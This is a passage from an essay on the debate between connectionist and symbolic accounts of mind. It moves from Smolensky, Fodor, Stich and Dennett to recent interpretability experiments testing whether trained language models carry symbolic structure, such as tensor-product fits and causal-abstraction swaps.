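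Smolensky answered that his critics had shown the limits of one early model, and that the field was already several years beyond it. A network could tell "ring" from "wring" if it had extra features that identify each verb. As for "high-sticked", he thought that attributing all-or-none behaviour to an all-or-none mechanism explained nothing. That is a fair complaint, but he did not then have a network that handled the case.

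Later networks removed much of the difficulty. Kirov and Cotterell trained a kind of network that engineers had developed for translation. One part reads the verb a sound at a time, and another produces the past tense a sound at a time, drawing on the input as needed. The network needs no triples, so *algal* and *algalgal* are different sequences. Each new sound also depends on those already produced, so the network can stick with one form once it has begun it. It had no built-in phonetic features and had to learn its own representation of each sound. Kirov and Cotterell say that such networks solve the task almost perfectly, and judge their errors to be often, though not always, like those people make. They consider most of Pinker and Prince's criticisms obsolete.

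The point about "ring" and "wring" still applies to any network whose input is sound alone. Success on the task also doesn't settle which view is right. Kirov and Cotterell set aside whether their networks use rules, and say they cannot tell whether a network contains one route or two. A network that never makes a mistake with "-ed" might implement the rule exactly, or it might have soft constraints that agree with the rule on every verb anyone has tried. The failures of the 1986 model no longer support the implementationalist view, but the later successes don't count against it either.

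### Facts that someone can simply state

McCarthy had a different complaint in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987), that networks lack elaboration tolerance, the ability of a representation to take additional phenomena into account. The network that recognised kitchens and bathrooms from their contents had only features of single rooms, so it could not represent a butler's pantry as the room between the kitchen and the dining room. McCarthy thought that adding this might require an entirely different network.

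McCarthy's second example was NETtalk, a network that learned to read English aloud by adjusting about 20,000 weights. An English reader who is told that *Q* stands for a "ch" sound and *X* for "sh" in the Chinese government's romanisation can use this at once. McCarthy wrote that the reader surely doesn't do so by instantly adjusting thousands of connections in the brain.

Smolensky accepted the complaint about elaboration tolerance and attributed the problem to the field's immaturity. He explained the Chinese names using the distinction between memorised rules and trained weights. When a reader meets a name with *Q*, the trained weights fail to settle quickly on a pronunciation, which leaves time for the slower process of recalling and applying the rule. This account predicts that readers will be aware of using the rule at first, that other conscious tasks will interfere with it, and that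 errors will be more common if the rule changes letters that English readers find easy to pronounce, such as *T* and *K*.

McCarthy was not satisfied with the reply. The *Notes on Proper Treatment of Connectionism (PTC)* object that it does not cover foreign words spelled like English ones, which readers pronounce differently because of the context. Given such a word, the trained network would settle at once on the wrong pronunciation. McCarthy thought "high-sticked" was an even stronger example.

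The complaint is no longer true of all networks. A current language model can use a new pronunciation rule as soon as someone types it into the model's input, without any change to the weights, though it may not follow the rule exactly. Smolensky expected symbolic descriptions to fit best for rules a system has been told, so this ability doesn't help much in deciding between his view and the implementationalist one.

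### Binding things to their roles

To represent the butler's pantry or the thought that John loves Mary, a network needs a pattern that records which thing fills which position in a relation. Smolensky's solution was the tensor product representation, which he credits to pressure from Rey, Fodor and Pylyshyn. Each thing, or filler, has its own pattern of activity, and so does each position, or role. The network has one unit for every pairing of a filler feature with a role feature. When a filler is bound to a role, each unit's activation is the product of the two feature values. The pattern for the whole thought is the sum of the patterns for its filler-role pairs.

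For example, suppose each filler and each role has two features. Let John's pattern be (2, 1) and Mary's (1, 3). Let the role of the one who loves be (1, 1), and the role of the one who is loved (1, −1). Multiplying each filler feature by each role feature gives the values of four units. The example omits the verb because it is the same in both thoughts.

| | Filler 1 × role 1 | Filler 1 × role 2 | Filler 2 × role 1 | Filler 2 × role 2 |
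|---|---|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mary as loved | 1 | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| **John loves Mary** (sum) | 3 | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| Mary as lover | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| John as loved | 2 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| **Mary loves John** (sum) | 3 | −1 | 4 | 2 |

Adding the patterns for John and Mary directly would give (3, 4) for both thoughts, whereas using the products gives each thought a different pattern. The network can also recover the patterns for John and Mary. Adding the first two numbers for "John loves Mary" and halving the result gives 2, and doing the same with the last two gives 1, so John's pattern is (2, 1). Subtracting instead of adding gives Mary's pattern, (1, 3).

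Changing the sign of the second and fourth numbers turns "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John". A layer with four fixed weights can therefore reverse who loves whom, and the same weights work for any other pair, including people who never appeared in training. Fodor and Pylyshyn said a network could not perform this sort of operation without implementing symbols.

The result is exact because the two roles do not overlap, meaning that multiplying them feature by feature and adding the products gives zero. If the second role is (1, −0.6) instead, the same method of finding the lover gives (2.2, 1.6), which is John's pattern plus a fifth of Mary's. In his reply to the commentators, Smolensky lists the disappearance of such overlap among the ideal conditions under which symbolic descriptions become accurate. Different weights would remove the error in this example, but when a network has more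 roles than role features, no fixed weighted sums can remove it for every choice of fillers.

An implementationalist can reasonably answer that the network could replace the blurred result with the nearest stored pattern, which is John's, and continue without error. Computer chips run programs exactly despite imperfect hardware in much the same way, by treating any voltage near the right value as a 1 or a 0. Inexact activations at the lower level are therefore compatible with exact rules at the higher level, as long as something corrects them before the errors accumulate.

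### Whether the parts are really there

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin rejected the solution in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990). In a symbolic system, a complex symbol cannot occur unless its parts occur too. For example, anyone who writes "John loves Mary" also writes "John". In the network, the four units have the values 3, 1, 4 and −2, so the pattern for John as lover, (2, 2, 1, 1), does not occur. They argued that only activations that actually occur can have effects, and that the parts therefore cannot explain what the network does.

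This is partly right. The same four numbers are also the sum of other products, such as the filler (3, 4) in the role (1, 0) plus the filler (1, −2) in the role (0, 1). The pattern alone therefore does not determine its parts, but the weights that use it may. If later layers recover John and Mary and never (3, 4), and if putting Bill in John's place changes their output as it should, then the division into John and Mary predicts what the network will do and the other division does not. A part can affect the sum without occurring separately, just as each person's weight affects the reading when two people stand on a scale.

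Fodor and McLaughlin's other objection is harder to meet. Smolensky had shown that a network can be systematic, but they wanted to know why minds have to be. The same kind of network could represent "John loves Mary" and have no pattern for "Mary loves John", so its systematicity would be an accident of its wiring. The objection also counts against symbolic systems, though perhaps less. A programmer can write a symbolic program that accepts the first sentence and rejects the second, just as the program for the rule of 78 has a line for 1 4 7. Symbols make systematic behaviour easy to get, but something else has to rule out the exceptions. In a trained network, some combination of the architecture, the training data and the learning procedure would have to do that, and researchers have to measure how systematic the result is.

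### Exact at which level?

Antony and Levine's charge that Smolensky had to choose between implementation and fantasy was part of a broader argument about levels. They wrote in their commentary that if the symbolic and connectionist accounts differ only in level, they do not conflict, and that if they do conflict, talk of levels and approximation is misleading. Using finer-grained concepts does not set connectionist accounts apart, because symbolic theories use them too. Linguists, for example, break words down into sounds, and sounds into features that few speakers have heard of. The remaining disagreement is about mechanism, namely whether the mind's operations respond to the structure of its representations.

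Antony and Levine did allow two harmless senses of "approximately correct". A theory may idealise by leaving out hardware faults, or it may describe only part of a larger system. Smolensky used the term "Extremist Fallacy" for the demand that he choose one of the two extreme views, and the John and Mary network supports his objection. When the roles do not overlap, the network carries out the reversal rule exactly, so it implements the rule by Antony and Levine's standard. When the roles overlap slightly and nothing cleans up the result, the same operations on the same kind of parts produce a small error, whose size is determined by the overlap. It would be odd to say that the parts explain the behaviour in the first case but are fantasy in the second. Yet the error isn't a hardware fault, since the units follow their equations exactly.

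The philosopher Robert Van Gulick argued that Smolensky's conflict with the implementationalists depends entirely on the demand for an exact, complete and precise account, terms that Smolensky never defined. Van Gulick saw no reason to expect such an account of the mind at any level, since neurons probably fit even a connectionist model only approximately. Without that demand, an approximate network model could implement an approximate symbolic theory, and the contradiction would disappear. He thought it better to ask which level offers the most illuminating generalisations. McCarthy also suspected that complete theories might not exist at the lower level, and compared the case to a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit and whose specification is incomplete.

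This is a serious problem for a theory of the brain, but it matters less for artificial networks, whose equations for units and weights hold by construction, apart from rounding in the computer that runs them. One can therefore ask how far a set of rules departs from this exact lower-level account. Smolensky also had a practical reason for keeping the question of exactness. A researcher who expects exact implementation will look for networks that carry out the basic operations of a symbolic program, while one who expects approximation will look for what the program leaves out.

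The implementationalist view could therefore still be true of particular networks. Distributed patterns don't refute it, because McCarthy's computer has them, and neither do noisy activations, because computer chips have those. But systematic behaviour alone doesn't establish it, since a network whose roles overlap slightly could pass most tests of systematicity. To test the view on a trained network, researchers need to find the network's fillers and roles, if it has any, and measure how much of its behaviour they predict. Researchers have since begun to do this with language models.

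## Whether an approximate rule describes anything real

On the limitivist view, rules that are only approximately true of a network still explain its behaviour within their limits. But the philosopher Stephen Stich argued in *From connectionism to eliminativism* that if Smolensky was right about the mind, then symbolic theories of the mind are false and the mental symbols they describe do not exist.

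### The fate of caloric

Stich compared symbolic psychology to the caloric theory of heat. In the late eighteenth century, Antoine Lavoisier held that heat was caused by caloric, an elastic fluid that soaks into bodies, with hotter bodies containing more of it. Sadi Carnot still assumed that this fluid flowed from hot to cold when he worked out an early form of the second law of thermodynamics. For many years the theory gave increasingly accurate predictions. Then the kinetic theory, in which heat is the motion of molecules, predicted and explained more, and physicists abandoned the caloric theory and stopped believing that caloric existed.

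A theory can therefore predict well even if the main thing it describes does not exist. But Stich acknowledged that a false theory can also be about real things. Ptolemy was badly wrong about how the planets move, but nobody concludes that there were no planets. Stich knew of no accepted criterion for deciding whether the objects of a false theory exist. He proposed looking in the new theory for something that the old objects might turn out to be. If everything in the new theory seems "deeply and fundamentally different" from the old objects, then the old objects do not exist. He admitted that this is a judgement call.

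He based his own judgement on how symbolic models handle learning. To model someone who stops believing that a hippie touched a debutante, they add a negation sign to an existing structure, and to model someone learning what an echidna is, they add a symbol for echidnas. Teaching a network either fact changes weights throughout the network, and typically no identifiable group of units stands for the hippie and the debutante both before and after.

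### Sixteen sentences and four hidden units

*Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) extended the argument to ordinary beliefs and desires and illustrated it with a small network of 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each input is a sentence coded as 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the property. "Dogs" is 11000011 and "fur" is 00001111. The training set had ten true sentences, such as "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Cats have gills". Backpropagation adjusted the weights until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in the training set.

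A conventional model of memory stores the fact that dogs have fur in a separate part, which a programmer can delete. Ramsey and colleagues could find no such part in their network. Many weights and hidden units contribute to each answer, and each also contributes to answers about other sentences. They trained another network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the original's in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the extra sentence. But they trained the new network separately instead of teaching the old one an extra fact, which weakens the comparison because some of the differences may have had nothing to do with the extra sentence.

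Ramsey and colleagues connect the network to beliefs through a claim about common sense, which they call propositional modularity. In the common-sense view, beliefs and desires are separate states, each with its own meaning and its own power to cause things. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Alice may want both to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant. Either desire could take her to the office, but perhaps only one of them did on a given morning. In the network, it makes no sense to ask whether the stored fact about dogs' fur was active or idle while the network answered a question about cats. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that nothing in the network is a belief in the ordinary sense, and that if networks like this are the best account of human memory, people have no beliefs. They think the same reasoning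 applies to desires.

They did not claim that such networks are the best account of memory. Their argument also applies only to networks offered as theories of the mind, in which information is widely spread and single hidden units have no obvious meaning. An implementationalist, who thinks networks only implement a symbolic mind, can therefore accept the whole argument and still hold that beliefs exist.

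Some critics suggested that the network's belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activation over its four hidden units when it receives that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues replied that people keep beliefs for years, while this pattern lasts only as long as the input. The network's disposition to produce the pattern does last, but it depends on the same weights as every other disposition, so one disposition cannot be active while another is idle.

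A harder objection to answer was that the network might store each sentence in a way that lets it be removed separately, even if casual inspection doesn't reveal this. A word processor may scatter a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knows the system can erase that sentence and leave the others alone. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a hidden order of this kind in their network would seriously undermine their argument, but they left it to critics to find one and report no attempt to remove a single sentence themselves. The network is also too simple to settle which belief led Alice to act. It turns one sentence into one number and never draws a conclusion from several beliefs, so it has no reasoning in which one belief could be active and another idle.

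### Why temperature survived

*Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* replies briefly to the eliminativist that quantum physics has no place for ordinary middle-sized objects as common sense conceives them, but it does not follow that there are no tables or chairs. Smolensky answered Stich by citing the kinetic theory of heat, the classic case of a lower-level theory that vindicated and refined a higher-level one, thermodynamics. He agreed that symbols in a network would not be the hard, stable items of the traditional theory and would turn out to be more abstract, as rigid bodies did in physics.

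Stich and Smolensky were looking at different parts of the caloric theory of heat. In the kinetic theory, temperature has a counterpart in the molecules' average energy, but caloric has none. Caloric was supposed to be a fluid whose total amount never changed, but friction produces heat for as long as someone keeps rubbing. Carnot's result about engines survived because it depends on heat passing from hot to cold, not on what heat is.

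The useful question is therefore which claims of the higher-level theory the lower level supports. In the network of Ramsey and colleagues, the claim that the network treats cats much like dogs is well supported, since it predicts the answer to "Cats have legs". The claim that each sentence has its own removable part may be false. Whether the network has beliefs then depends on how much we require of something before we call it a belief. The philosopher William Lycan was willing to give up large parts of the common-sense theory and still call what remained belief. Ramsey and colleagues objected that by this standard phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, also exists and is really oxygen. I doubt this dispute over a word has an answer, but experiments can settle which claims about the network are true.

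### Imperfect systems and changing parts

In a commentary on Smolensky's article, the philosophers Andrew Woodfield and Adam Morton argued that a symbolic theory can be only approximately true of people and still describe something real. A brain might really be a symbol system even though it falls short of the idealised definition of one, just as we still call a heart with a leaking valve a heart.

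Woodfield and Morton suggested that people carry out symbolic processes by carrying out network processes, as someone enters into a contract by signing their name, and that the contract exists as much as the signature does. They added that the higher level sometimes explains the lower one. For example, a child's hand, head and mouth move as they do because the child is eating jelly with a spoon. Smolensky could not see how the comparison with contracts would work. A signature binds people because others recognise it and act accordingly, and he asked what inside a brain would recognise the activity of units as a symbol. His objection is a problem for the comparison, but it does not affect the point about idealisation. Woodfield and Morton did not say how far a system may fall short of an idealised description before the description stops applying.

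Robert Van Gulick was less interested in exactness. The laws for a gas are less precise than the mechanics of its molecules, but they may be more important for many explanations. Following the philosopher Hilary Putnam, he expected higher-level laws to be more important where the regularities they describe stay the same through large changes in the parts. The parts matter most when changing them alters those regularities.

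Ramsey and colleagues trained two networks that both answer "true" for "Dogs have fur" but have different weights. They count this against beliefs, because the networks that store this fact share no feature describable in terms of units and weights, and so do not form a natural kind. By Van Gulick's reasoning, the lack of a shared feature makes the higher-level description more valuable, since that description holds for both networks.

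The comparison with gases partly supports each side. Two samples of gas at the same temperature can differ in the position and speed of every molecule, which is why a law about temperature is useful. But the samples also share an average that physicists can calculate from the molecules, and nobody has calculated anything comparable for the two networks. Until someone does, the networks' agreement may reflect only the sentences they were both trained on, and gives little reason to expect them to agree about anything else.

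### How many exceptions a real pattern can have

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to measure how well an imperfect description fits. He printed six frames of 900 dots each, using one program that alternated ten black dots with ten white ones and added a different amount of random error to each frame. In one frame almost every dot is right, and another looks like pure noise. On Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if a description that uses it and lists all the exceptions is shorter than a list of every dot.

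The plain list takes 900 bits, one for each dot. Suppose that stating the rule and the number of exceptions takes 50 bits. The exceptions can then be listed by position, which takes 10 bits for each, but it is more efficient to number all the possible sets of exceptions and give the number of the right set. For example, there are about 2^418 ways to choose 90 dots out of 900, so 418 bits are enough for 90 exceptions.

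| Dots that break the rule | Rule plus a list of positions | Rule plus the number of the set |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (1%) | 140 bits | 120 bits |
| 90 (10%) | 950 bits | 468 bits |
| 225 (25%) | 2,300 bits | 776 bits |
| 450 (50%) | 4,550 bits | 945 bits |

With the efficient code, the rule still describes a real pattern when a quarter of the dots break it, though it saves only 124 bits. When half the dots break it, it saves nothing. A list of the exceptions' positions is already too long to save any bits at 10%, but this does not count against the pattern, because Dennett requires only that a shorter description exist, whether or not anyone has found it. Giving each frame a name and sending only the name would not save bits, because a system that could name every possible frame would need names 900 bits long.

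Dennett also considers a world whose lowest-level law is known exactly, as it is for an artificial network. In John Conway's Game of Life, each cell of a grid is on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on turns on, a cell with exactly two stays as it was, and any other cell turns off. A five-cell arrangement called a glider reappears one square further along the diagonal after four ticks. Someone who thinks in terms of gliders can predict large arrangements without working out every cell, though stray debris can break a glider and spoil the prediction. An arrangement of around 10^13 cells could play chess, and an observer who worked out a good chess move would often predict its next state with a tiny fraction of the effort needed to compute every cell. Knowing the exact law for the cells is therefore no reason to deny that the arrangement is playing chess.

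The philosopher Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find a pattern so much better than beliefs and desires that people would stop describing each other in those terms. Dennett grants that a description in terms of neurons would eventually predict more of what the higher-level description treats as noise, but it might take too much calculation for anyone to use. By Dennett's criterion, rules can describe something real in a network even if its weights predict the same behaviour better.

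### Testing a rule or goal ascribed to a network

A short description of old data can fit by luck, so a rule or goal ascribed to a network should also predict new cases not used to find it. Dennett illustrates this with betting. Nobody has become rich by betting on the elaborate patterns astrologers see in events, but someone who uses people's beliefs and desires to bet on what they will do does far better than chance.

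The description should also correctly predict what happens when someone changes the things it mentions. Dennett thinks anyone who finds a predictive pattern has already found a causal power. His example is a restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch", which draws a larger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. What the sign means to passers-by predicts the size of the crowd better than its colour does, and one can check this by changing each in turn. Prediction alone would not be enough, because a falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one. If a network is supposed to store a fact separately, researchers should be able to remove that fact and leave the rest. If it is supposed to pursue a goal, moving the goal should change what it does.

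Finally, we need to know when the description holds and when to stop relying on it. The computer scientist David Touretzky discussed a thermostat that turns on a furnace whenever the temperature falls below a set point. That rule describes the thermostat well, although the thermostat contains no symbols. But when the switch closes, it bounces for a few milliseconds, and the furnace flickers. Touretzky asked whether the effects that only a network theory can explain would be just as trivial. Smolensky replied that one should use the equations for the switch to derive how long the bouncing makes the furnace depart from the rule. The same equations should show when the rule will not appear at all, for instance if the temperature swings too quickly for the thermostat to settle.

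Temperature meets all three conditions, and so does Ohm's law in Smolensky's circuit network. The caloric theory predicted new cases for decades but failed when people made heat by friction. Ramsey and colleagues looked for separate beliefs, and the decisive intervention would have been to try to remove one.

The limits of approximate descriptions matter especially for goals, because two descriptions can predict equally well on average and disagree about an important case. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who attribute slightly different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Both predict her behaviour reliably for years, but Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones does not. If she does, Jones can treat his error as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them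 had described her real beliefs, but their different predictions still matter to anyone who needs to know what she will do. He allows that someone who had examined the lower-level details closely enough might have predicted her suicide, and in an artificial network researchers can read and change every weight.

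## How closely symbolic descriptions fit trained networks

Ramsey, Stich and Garon looked for separate beliefs in their network but did not report trying to remove one. Researchers now routinely replace or swap part of a trained network's internal state in the way a symbolic description requires, then check whether the network's behaviour changes as the description predicts.

### Swapping one step of a calculation

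Suppose a network receives four items and has to answer "yes" if the left and right pairs both match, or if neither does. In one symbolic account, the network checks the left pair, checks the right pair, and compares the two results. Correct answers alone don't support this account, because the network could reach them another way. A better test is to run the network on two inputs and copy the result of one step from the second run into the first.

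| Run | Left pair matches? | Right pair matches? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A A B C | yes | no | no |
| D E F F | no | yes | no |
| A A B C, with the left result from D E F F | no | no | yes |

Both original answers are "no", but the algorithm predicts that the swap will produce a "yes". The researcher copies the activations that are supposed to hold the left result and checks whether the network's answer changes. If the network's answer matches the algorithm's in every swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The share of swaps in which the two answers match measures how well the algorithm fits.

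The researcher first has to find the left result, which may be spread over many units, as John's pattern was in the tensor product example. They do this with an alignment map, which converts the activations into a new set of numbers and assigns some of these to each step. They then swap the relevant numbers and convert the numbers back into activations. The simplest map picks out single units. A linear map uses weighted sums of units, which was enough to recover John and Mary. A non-linear map can itself be a neural network trained to make the swaps succeed.

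### A map that can fit anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it, if the map between the two can be arbitrarily complicated. The proof also requires a few assumptions, which they consider reasonable. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Each layer must have a different state for every input and, for every possible output, at least one state that leads to it. The network must also have enough units, in the right order, to assign some to every step of the algorithm.

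The proof works because a layer with a different state for every input has lost no information about the input. A flexible enough map can recover the input from the state, compute each step of the algorithm itself, and after a swap select a state that happens to produce the required answer. The network then supplies little more than a label for each input.

Sutter and colleagues also found this problem in practice, in a small network they trained on the matching-pairs task. With linear maps, the three-step algorithm fitted the early layers well and the third layer much worse, which seemed to show where the network keeps its intermediate results. With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly, so this apparent evidence disappeared. A flexible map even succeeded in more than 80% of swaps on an untrained network with random weights.

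They then tested Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved throughout training. In the test sentences, two people such as Juana and Kristi find something, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply "Juana". The algorithm determines whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. With flexible maps, it fitted untrained models of every size almost perfectly. It also fitted, less closely, the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task.

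The fit collapsed when the test sentences contained names absent from the map's own training, so the map had evidently learned something about the particular names it was trained on. Linear maps followed the largest model's actual performance during training more closely, though they sometimes scored better than the model did. Sutter and colleagues are therefore inclined to trust linear maps here, but say they cannot justify this formally.

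Dennett's dot patterns posed the same problem, since giving a frame a short name only moves the information into the list of names. Some remedies from an earlier debate about interpreting networks resemble his because they penalize complex maps. A good fit is therefore evidence for a symbolic description only if the map is simple and the fit holds in cases that nobody used to find the map.

### Replacing a network's representations with an equation

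*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) used a much more restricted map, based on the tensor product representation of Smolensky, one of the paper's four authors.

Their first example is a network that reverses lists of letters. One half, the encoder, turns a list such as Q M Z into a single vector, which is just a list of numbers. The other half, the decoder, turns the vector into Z M Q. McCoy and colleagues approximate the encoder's vector with the equation

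vector = W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b

where *f* is the pattern for a letter, *r* is the pattern for its position, and ⊗ and Σ stand for the multiplying and adding used for John and Mary. *W* and *b* stretch, rotate and shift the result. The researchers decide what counts as a position, and a training procedure finds the patterns, *W* and *b* that bring the equation's vectors as close as possible to the encoder's. They then feed the equation's vector to the decoder. If it still produces Z M Q, the equation has successfully replaced everything the encoder did.

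The equation can't fit every network. If positions count from the left, it requires the vector for Q M Z, minus the vector for Q S, plus the vector for V S, to equal the vector for V M Z. Nothing in the encoder's design guarantees this. The training procedure also only reproduces vectors and uses no information about whether the decoder gives the right answer, so it can't succeed by the method in Sutter and colleagues' proof, where the map selects a state based on the answer that state produces.

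McCoy and colleagues trained four kinds of network on three tasks: copying a list of letters, reversing it, and taking letters alternately from its two ends. They used a multi-layer perceptron, which passes the whole list forward through its layers; a recurrent network, which reads one letter at a time; a Transformer, the design behind most language models; and a Transformer that must compress the whole list into one vector. They trained ten networks for each of the 12 combinations of network type and task, and tried five ways of defining positions in the list.

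The best definition of a letter's position gives its distance from both ends of the list. With it, the decoder produced the entire correct output for more than 99% of test lists on average in 11 of the 12 combinations, and for 97.3% in the other, the squeezed Transformer reversing lists. Defining a letter's position by its two neighbours, much as Rumelhart and McClelland's triples did for sounds, worked less well in every case, even though it allowed 729 positions instead of 21, so the best definition's success isn't simply due to having more numbers to adjust. An equation that ignored positions failed on all three tasks, but it worked for networks trained to put letters in alphabetical order, where the original order doesn't matter.

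### Sentences, code and logic in language models

Each layer of a language model produces one vector for each token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark), rather than a single vector for the whole sentence. In the models that McCoy and colleagues studied, a token's vector can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the full stop's vector is the first that can contain information about the whole sentence.

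McCoy and colleagues examined the vectors for full stops in seven models with public weights, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They chose models that could run on a single graphics processor, which are much smaller than the leading commercial systems. For each model, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the preceding words from the full stop's vector, then gave it the equation's vector. The reconstructions were perfect for simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", with subject, verb and object as the roles. For lists of three to five nouns, they were about as good as those from the model's own vectors.

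For sentences with more varied grammar, roles based on word order fitted much better than roles based on grammatical structure. The full stops have a symbolic structure, but it is closer to a numbered list than to a syntax tree.

In these experiments a separate decoder produced the output, so they do not show that the language model itself uses the structure. McCoy and colleagues therefore tested GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. The problems included calculating 7 + −6 × 3, choosing the conclusion that follows from two premises, predicting the output of a short program and turning an active sentence into a passive one. In every layer, they replaced the vectors for the part of each input that varied, and let GPT-OSS continue from there.

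With the best choice of roles, GPT-OSS's accuracy on each task stayed within about 2.4 percentage points of normal. The researchers wrote rules for each task to assign these roles, such as one that labels a word as an adjective describing the object. Each token's vector also had to include the earlier tokens, with roles that specify how they relate to the current one. The researchers supplied this analysis to the equation, whereas GPT-OSS has to compute it from the text.

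### Editing one part of a thought

Fodor and McLaughlin objected that the pattern for John does not occur when a network represents "John loves Mary", and therefore cannot affect what the network does. Researchers can test this objection by subtracting one filler-role pair from a network's vectors, adding another, and checking whether the output changes accordingly.

For example, McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS the problem −2 + 3 × −4 and edited its vectors to replace 3 with 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. They also edited its vectors for "The economists stopped the polite tourists" to move "polite" from the object to the subject. GPT-OSS should then respond as if the economists were polite, not the tourists. They tried 31 kinds of edit.

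| Edit | Output changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| Replace a number in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Change which function a program calls | 95% |
| Move a letter from one list to another in a program | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 95.8% |
| Average of all 31 kinds | 90.3% |

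Most of the kinds in the table are above the average, so some of the others must do considerably worse. Even so, the results are strong evidence against Fodor and McLaughlin's objection, because the parts affect what the network does even though they never occur separately. Replacing a word worked almost as well as before when the researchers edited only that word's own vectors, but moving a word worked much less well. Information about a word's position is apparently spread over the vectors of other words too.

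McCoy and colleagues also left some pairs of letters or words and positions, such as "C in third place", out when fitting the equation, then tested it on inputs that contained them. If a network had an unrelated pattern for every pair, knowing its patterns for C elsewhere and for other letters in third place would not help. Someone who knew the familiar pairs and guessed the rest would place three unfamiliar letters correctly one time in six. The equation generally did far better than guessing, except for the Transformer that took letters from both ends and for arithmetic in GPT-OSS.

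This experiment withheld pairs from the equation but not from the networks. In other experiments that McCoy and colleagues discuss, networks often failed on new combinations. One network trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject made frequent errors when the word was the object. This may be because training produces systematic patterns only for combinations that occur in the data. If so, Fodor and McLaughlin's other objection, that nothing about such a network guarantees systematicity, would still hold.

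### How to read the remaining errors

McCoy and colleagues interpret their results as supporting the limitivist view. The edits work too often for symbols to be a fiction, as eliminativists claim, and fail too often for GPT-OSS to be an exact symbol system. But an implementationalist could answer that some of the failures may come from the equation. If the researchers chose slightly wrong roles or estimated the patterns imprecisely, their edits would sometimes fail even on a network that followed symbolic rules exactly. The 90.3% accuracy reflects the combined error of the network and the description, so it can't be used to work out how much comes from each.

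The full stops provide better evidence. The separate decoder reconstructed 71% of varied sentences exactly from vectors in GPT-OSS's middle layer, but 96% from the equation's approximations of those vectors, even though it was trained on the real ones. McCoy and colleagues infer that the real vectors have the symbolic structure in a noisy form, and that the equation removes the noise. A wrong equation would be unlikely to improve the decoder's results, so the implementationalist cannot easily blame the equation here.

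However, "noise" may be the wrong word. A language model also uses a full stop's vector for things other than recording the sentence, such as helping to predict what comes next. The equation may remove an imperfection, or it may remove information that GPT-OSS needs and the decoder doesn't. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the departures from exact symbols help networks combine strict structure with looser statistical knowledge, but they leave this question for later work.

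The researchers also say that their method tests how a network represents structure, but does not explain how the network produces those representations or uses them. They compare themselves to biologists who describe a finished feather without studying how feathers grow. In the arithmetic problems, for example, the equation for 7 + −6 × 3 adds up one term for each symbol in its role, and has no term for the product −18. GPT-OSS must calculate the product from these vectors in the parts of the network that the researchers left alone.

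### Subtraction by many partial clues

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined how four language models complete prompts such as "226 – 68 =". The models had no special training in arithmetic and had to answer immediately, with a number no greater than 1,000 in the main experiments. The figures below are for Llama 3 8B, and the other three models gave similar results.

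The researchers looked for the components that matter by replacing one component's activation with its activation on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measuring how far the answer shifted. They found a few components that copy information about the numbers and the operation to the last position, and a series of later layers that compute the answer there. When they set all the other components to their average activations, the model retained 96% of its performance, measured by the score it gave the correct answer. In each of the later layers, about 200 units, or 1.5% of the total, were enough.

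They then plotted each important unit's activation for every pair of numbers. One unit is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the score of every number in that range. Other units respond when one of the two numbers is in a certain range. The researchers listed such patterns, and 91% of the 3,200 most important units for each operation matched at least one. Together, units like these can single out an answer even if none of them calculates it. In the following invented example, each of three units adds one point to some of the possible answers.

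| Candidate for 226 − 68 | From 150 to 180 | From 140 to 165 | Ends in 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 160 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the clues need no particular order. No part of it corresponds to the school rule of borrowing from the tens column. It closely resembles Smolensky's circuit network, whose answers followed Ohm's law even though the network did not contain the law. The units are soft constraints, and the rule of subtraction describes their combined output when enough of them favour the right number.

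The resemblance is weaker for individual units. Smolensky expected single units to have no meaning in terms people would recognise, but "the result is between 150 and 180" is easy to understand, even if few people think about subtraction that way. The matching was also fairly loose, since a unit counted as fitting a pattern if the overlap between the prompts that activated it and those the pattern predicts exceeded 0.6. The researchers located and tested the important components only with prompts that the model answered correctly, so the 96% figure provides little information about the model's mistakes, where a rule and a bag of clues should differ most.

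The results for GPT-OSS and Llama can both be right. A network could represent a problem as numbers in definite roles and still combine those numbers using many partial clues. The symbolic description would then be fairly accurate about what the network represents but quite inaccurate about how it calculates. However, the two groups studied arithmetic in different models, and GPT-OSS may not use the same method as Llama.

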